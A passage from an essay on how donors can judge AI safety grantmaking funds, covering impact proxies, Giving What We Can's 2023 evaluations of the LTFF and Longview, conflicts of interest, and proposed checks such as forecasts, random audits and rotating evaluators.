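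This research applies only partly to small safety grants. Li and Agha, like Fang and colleagues, studied projects that the NIH had already funded, mostly in established fields. Safety funds also get applications from beginners and people with confused ideas, and fund managers can probably recognise many of the weakest ones. For borderline applications, they usually have fewer reviewers and shorter track records to go on than the NIH does, so there is little reason to expect them to predict success better. Knowing the applicant well might help, but these studies didn't test that. They also measured success mostly by papers and citations. If a reviewer correctly favoured important work that few people cited, Fang and colleagues would have counted that as a bad prediction.

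### Papers, citations, jobs and further funding

Safety funders often use the same stand-ins for impact, such as the number of papers, because they are easy to count. Counting papers will identify many projects that produced nothing, but it misses safety researchers' forum posts, software and advice to officials. Someone who finds a way to make an AI model help with a biological attack may be right to publish nothing. If funders reward the number of papers, researchers can also split one result across three.

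Citations show that other people noticed the work. But Fang and colleagues note that average citations per paper roughly doubled between 1980 and 2004, which makes newer grants look more productive. Papers also get more citations in a crowded field. If Shlegeris is right that too many people worked on interpretability, that overcrowding partly explains the field's citation counts. AI companies may also cite a safety paper most when it helps them build more powerful models.

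A later job is a better sign of success for grants that help people change careers, because employers examine candidates closely. But if a funded engineer joins a large AI company, one funder may be pleased that the company has another safety researcher, while another may think the engineer is helping the company move faster, especially if the job turns out to involve ordinary product work. A talented engineer might also have got the job without the grant.

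Whether a project gets further funding depends on how much money is available as well as on the project itself. In early 2022, when FTX was spending freely, a mediocre project could raise money more easily than a good one could a year later. Later funders may also defer to earlier ones, as some of Manifund's regrantors did in their comments.

These signs may not be independent, even when they agree. A paper helps the engineer get a job, and the job impresses the next funder, so the paper, the job and the next grant may all rest on one reviewer's opinion of the paper. The absence of any sign is often more informative. If the engineer has no paper, forum post, software or further work in the field after three years, the grant probably achieved little, although Sempere found that a few grantees had done work that was hard to locate.

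## How can a donor judge a fund whose results are hard to measure?

A donor choosing between two AI safety funds won't be able to tell from their results for years which one picks better projects, but can examine how each fund picks them. The donor can read the reasoning behind a few grants and see whether the managers took the case against each one seriously. The donor can also ask whether the staff know the field and follow their own procedures, who has influence over them, and whether they admit mistakes.

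A manager who writes well can make a weak project sound sensible, and careful procedures don't help much if the managers are wrong about what makes AI dangerous. Most of the useful documents are private, and no fund will share them with a donor giving $5,000. Giving What We Can has tried to examine funds on donors' behalf. In 2023 it looked into six charity evaluators and grantmakers, including the LTFF and Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund.

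### What Longview showed Giving What We Can

*Evaluation report* (Townsend, 2023) describes Giving What We Can's review of the Emerging Challenges Fund. Longview let Giving What We Can read almost the full case for several of the fund's grants. For the rest, Longview provided what it had told donors, which generally left out some of the considerations. It also shared its internal guidance, an annotated list of its advisers, and some or all of its reasoning on six past grants or investigations.

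Townsend looked beyond the fund's own grants because money is interchangeable. If the fund pays $100,000 for a project that one of Longview's rich clients would have supported anyway, it effectively leaves the client with $100,000 for something else. A donor to the fund therefore has to trust Longview's other choices and its coordination with other funders. Townsend saw many signs of such coordination but didn't check detailed examples.

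For one of the fund's grants, which was for technical work, Longview had consulted two well-qualified independent advisers and made some of the funding depend on how the first year went. Townsend found no important gaps in the reasoning, but didn't know the field and had to take most of the key premises on trust. A donor who follows this recommendation is relying on Giving What We Can, which relied on Longview, which relied partly on its advisers.

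Another grant, several years old, had gone to an organisation that Giving What We Can knew well. Longview had forecast some key figures for it but never systematically checked the forecasts. Townsend compared them with public information and found that the grantee had done at least as well as predicted. This is some evidence of Longview's good judgement, though from a single grant.

Townsend saw only one project that Longview had considered thoroughly and then not funded, which made it hard to tell how well Longview decides what to reject. The report also doesn't describe the grants it examined as a random sample. Suppose a fund has made 100 grants and reasoned well about 30 of them. If the fund chooses which six a reviewer reads, all six can be well-reasoned. If the reviewer draws six at random, the chance that all six are well-reasoned is about one in 2,000.

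### Why Giving What We Can split its money evenly

Giving What We Can's *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* gave the LTFF a more mixed review. It found that the fund had high-quality applicants, a good basic process for choosing among them and plenty of room for more money, but needed to record more and better reasoning about its grants and answer applicants faster. Giving What We Can thought both problems arose mainly because the fund had struggled to keep up with the growth in applications.

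Townsend thought Longview had the better procedures but didn't conclude that it made better grants. The LTFF was more likely to pay for projects that nobody else would have funded, while Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund was more likely to replace other donors' money. Giving What We Can found no clear reason to prefer either, so it recommended both and split its new Risks and Resilience Fund equally between them.

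Splitting donations evenly between two funds limits how much donors lose if the reviews teach them nothing about which is better. If one fund did twice as much good per dollar as the other, donors would still do three quarters as much good as if they had given everything to the better one.

Giving What We Can also recommended the LTFF partly because it knew of no clearly better option for reducing catastrophic risks, although it hadn't yet evaluated Founders Pledge's fund in the same area. One reader had assumed that the LTFF was at least comparable to GiveWell because both were on the same list of recommendations. A former Giving What We Can researcher replied that the aim was to help donors do the most good by their own worldview, which may not mean giving to the most thoroughly vetted fund. This policy is coherent, but someone skimming a list of "top-rated" funds could easily miss it.

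Giving What We Can did turn some evaluators down. In the same year, it declined to rely on Animal Charity Evaluators' recommendations, and it passed over that group's grants programme partly because it thought EA Funds' Animal Welfare Fund was slightly better. The two catastrophic-risk funds faced little competition because Giving What We Can reviewed no others in that area and had no way to rank the two.

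Each evaluation took about 10 researcher-days on average, including planning and correspondence. Giving What We Can's *Risks and Resilience Fund* page lists payments to each fund of $619,455.74, £174,895.16 and €61,088.03 between October 2024 and July 2026. Including two earlier rounds, each fund received a little over $1 million, so about 20 researcher-days of work directed more than $2 million, not counting what donors gave to the funds directly.

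### No second evaluation

Giving What We Can never re-evaluated either fund. *GWWC's 2024 evaluations of evaluators* covered a global health fund and two programmes run by Animal Charity Evaluators. The next round covered GiveWell and the Happier Lives Institute, which looks for charities that improve people's wellbeing. *GWWC's 2025 evaluations of evaluators* listed the LTFF and the Emerging Challenges Fund among the next priorities, but both announced their closure first. The 2023 verdicts therefore guided donations for nearly three years, during which the LTFF changed its host and many of its working conditions.

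In 2026 Giving What We Can approached eight possible evaluators of catastrophic-risk projects, but only Longview's Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund was available and ready for a review. Giving What We Can aimed to have the results by December. Until it finishes a wider set of evaluations in early 2027, it expects to hold at least part of the money donors have given since October. If no fund passes, its own researchers, advised by experts, will probably choose projects.

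Waiting is reasonable because the main candidate, TAIF, has a new team and no published grants. Waiting is less attractive to a donor who agrees with EA Funds that new organisations need money before the AI companies' shareholders start giving. Such a donor can give to TAIF now, but will be relying on its staff's plans and past careers.

### How close were the reviewers to the funds?

Giving What We Can had started the Emerging Challenges Fund in 2022, asked Longview to manage it and written its grant reports. It stopped writing the reports partway through the evaluation to reduce the conflict of interest. Giving What We Can and Longview were also both projects of Effective Ventures, which housed the LTFF too. Townsend thanks three people for comments on a draft, all of whom worked for Founders Pledge or Effective Giving, which are also part of the effective altruism movement.

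Townsend disclosed these ties and criticised Giving What We Can for leaving the possible downsides of grants out of the public reports it wrote, although Longview's internal documents usually discussed them. An organisation protecting its reputation could have omitted that finding.

Even so, disclosure doesn't make a reviewer independent. Giving What We Can wants to help evaluators improve as well as judge them, which probably gets it better access to private files. This aim also gives it a reason to be gentle, because a fund that feels unfairly treated can refuse to cooperate next time. An accounting firm or a university team would lose less if a fund refused, but would need far more than 10 days to learn which AI safety projects are plausible.

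### Does a track record belong to a fund or to its people?

The Long-Term Future Fund's managers retired its name because Caleb Parikh thought its record mostly reflected particular people's judgement. The fund's team had already changed a good deal. Asya Bergal's *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* mentions two managers who left after she joined, three permanent managers who joined and then left, and several guests who came and went. Oliver Habryka, who wrote most of the April 2019 explanations, was still a manager when the fund closed. A donor who gave in 2023 because of those explanations was still backing their main author, but with mostly different colleagues.

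But some of a fund's strengths can survive a change of staff. Two of the three reasons Giving What We Can gave for recommending the LTFF were its applicants and its need for money, and neither depends much on who the managers are. TAIF has the same host, a similar open application form and Parikh as an adviser, so it may well attract similar applicants. But the old managers' skill at choosing among borderline projects doesn't carry over to TAIF, and that skill matters most when one manager decides nearly alone.

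Lightcone Commons lets funders judge individual evaluators. Funders can read the evaluations and see where their donation would go under each evaluator's ranking. The platform also encourages evaluators to write about their taste, strategy and predictions. A funder can therefore compare two evaluators on the same application, which is impossible when a fund publishes only its final decision.

These records mostly show how people reason. At launch, the platform had no system for scoring evaluators on what their chosen projects later achieved, and the first round had no past choices to score. Habryka expects evaluators who don't join the discussions to attract less money, which would give a persuasive evaluator an advantage over a quiet one who is right more often. After a few years, funders could look back at each evaluator's ten highest-ranked projects, including any that nobody funded, but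 small donors can't do this because the platform looks for funders likely to give at least $50,000 in a round. Manifund, by contrast, makes its regrantors' grants public.

Austin Chen has published a rare comparison of investors' early choices with later results. In Manifold Markets' *Austin's Scores*, he scored a set of small forecasting projects after people had invested in them. His impression was that the investors, including himself, had not been very good at picking the winners. The set was small, and Chen was both the only judge and an investor, but few grantmakers have been this critical of their own choices.

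A reputation is also less informative when an evaluator has little time. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round had more than 200 applications and a nominal 30 hours to evaluate them, or less than nine minutes each. He has often spent more than that, sometimes several times as much, and still felt he had too little time.

### Giving through a fund or choosing directly

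EA Funds argues that most individual donors will achieve more through a fund. Donors tend to hear about established organisations with communications staff, which usually need the money least, while a fund sees hundreds of small projects that haven't attracted attention yet. Its managers also learn from the results of earlier grants, and it can spread the cost of legal checks and payments over many grants. Giving What We Can adds that fund managers' expertise is especially valuable in a field that changes quickly and is hard to measure. It recommends no individual charities for reducing catastrophic risks.

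EA Funds acknowledges that some well-connected donors can find better opportunities than a fund would. A researcher who has worked beside a student for a year may know more about the student's ability than a fund manager could learn in four hours. But the student also has to be a better choice than the weakest projects the fund would support. The researcher may find that hard to judge, knowing perhaps five possible recipients when the LTFF received 878 applications in a year.

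Direct donors also protect the field from shared blind spots. Parikh and Habryka have evaluated projects for several funders, so if they undervalue some kind of work, those funders could all refuse an applicant for much the same reason. A donor with different knowledge can fund that applicant, although one who knows less will more often fund projects that others had good reason to refuse.

Donors using Lightcone Commons can choose projects directly or follow evaluators, which costs an extra 2% of the money they give. Habryka suggests spending 50 hours to choose projects directly, or 10 hours to follow evaluators the donor doesn't yet know. For someone giving $100,000, following evaluators would therefore cost an extra $2,000 and save 40 hours, or roughly $50 per hour saved. For someone giving $1 million at the standard rate, it would cost roughly $500 per hour saved, which might pay for an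 adviser of their own. The platform expects new evaluators to spend a minimum of about 50 hours at the start, so a donor who chooses directly takes on much the same job.

### Four ways to check a fund

People have proposed several checks that would show donors more than a fund's own account does. The table gives rough costs.

| Check | Cost | Who has tried it | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
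| Forecasts recorded before payment | About 10 minutes per grant, plus time to check them | Longview, for some grants | Whether managers are overconfident |
| Paid outside review | About 80 hours for a short one | The LTFF commissioned some; the MacArthur Foundation had a much longer one | Whether the reasoning and procedures are sound |
| Random audit of past grants | About 150 hours for 30 grants, at five hours each | Apparently no AI safety fund, at least publicly | How often grants produce nothing |
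| Rotating evaluators | 40 to 50 hours to prepare each newcomer, by Lightcone's estimate | Survival and Flourishing Fund | Whether decisions depend on who makes them |

Forecasts are easy to make, but a fund has to check all of them. Townsend found that Longview made forecasts optional and verified them only when it renewed a grant. Suppose a fund gives each of 20 projects a 70% chance of success, and 14 succeed. The fund checks a forecast only when the grantee asks for more money, which 10 of the successful grantees and one of the other six do. It will see that 10 of 11 projects succeeded and conclude that its forecasts were too cautious, even though 70% of all its projects succeeded, as predicted. Setting a fixed date for checking every forecast would avoid this. Outside pressure may also help. In 2023, Giving What We Can named forecast reviews as a weakness of GiveWell's, and two years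 later it reported progress on them.

An 80-hour outside review would cost about $4,800 at the $60 an hour that EA Funds offered its managers. In that time, a reviewer could assess procedures and a few grants but would learn little about results. To evaluate its nuclear programme, the MacArthur Foundation had reviewers conduct 62 interviews over 20 months, including 30 with experts, funders and other outsiders. That would be excessive for a fund making $40,000 grants, but even five or six interviews with people who received no money would add information that grantees' own reports can't provide. Before it knows the result, the fund should also promise to publish the review, since donors don't seem to have seen the reviews that the LTFF commissioned.

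A cheaper option is to pay a contractor to write an annual update. *End of year fund updates are great* estimates that a contractor could do most of the work in 40 hours or less. Donors would learn more about what the fund has done, but a contractor working from the managers' material is unlikely to uncover mistakes the managers missed.

Auditing a random sample of LTFF grants would show roughly what share produced nothing, which the argument over the $100,000 video game left open. Auditing 30 grants would cost about $9,000 at the same hourly rate, or less than 0.03% of what the fund gave away. If 12 of the 30 had produced nothing, the true share for all 820 or so grants would probably lie between 25% and 58%. That range is wide, but it would rule out the claim that nearly all of them failed, or that hardly any did. The audit would be much worse at finding rare successes, because a sample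 of 30 could easily contain none.

The LTFF is a good fund to audit because it has closed, so a bad result could no longer reduce its donations. But several of its managers still make grants elsewhere, so an outsider should choose which grants to review. Including some rejected applications would also show whether the fund turned away projects that later did well.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund already rotates its evaluators. It named six in 2024, three on the main track and three on special tracks. Its 2025 list names all three special-track evaluators again but none of the main-track ones. If new evaluators rate a returning grantee much lower than the previous ones did, donors learn that the earlier grant may have depended on who was judging. Rotation also makes it harder for an applicant's friends to keep control of the money. But new evaluators may not know that an earlier grant went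 badly, and people who serve only once don't build a record that donors can judge.
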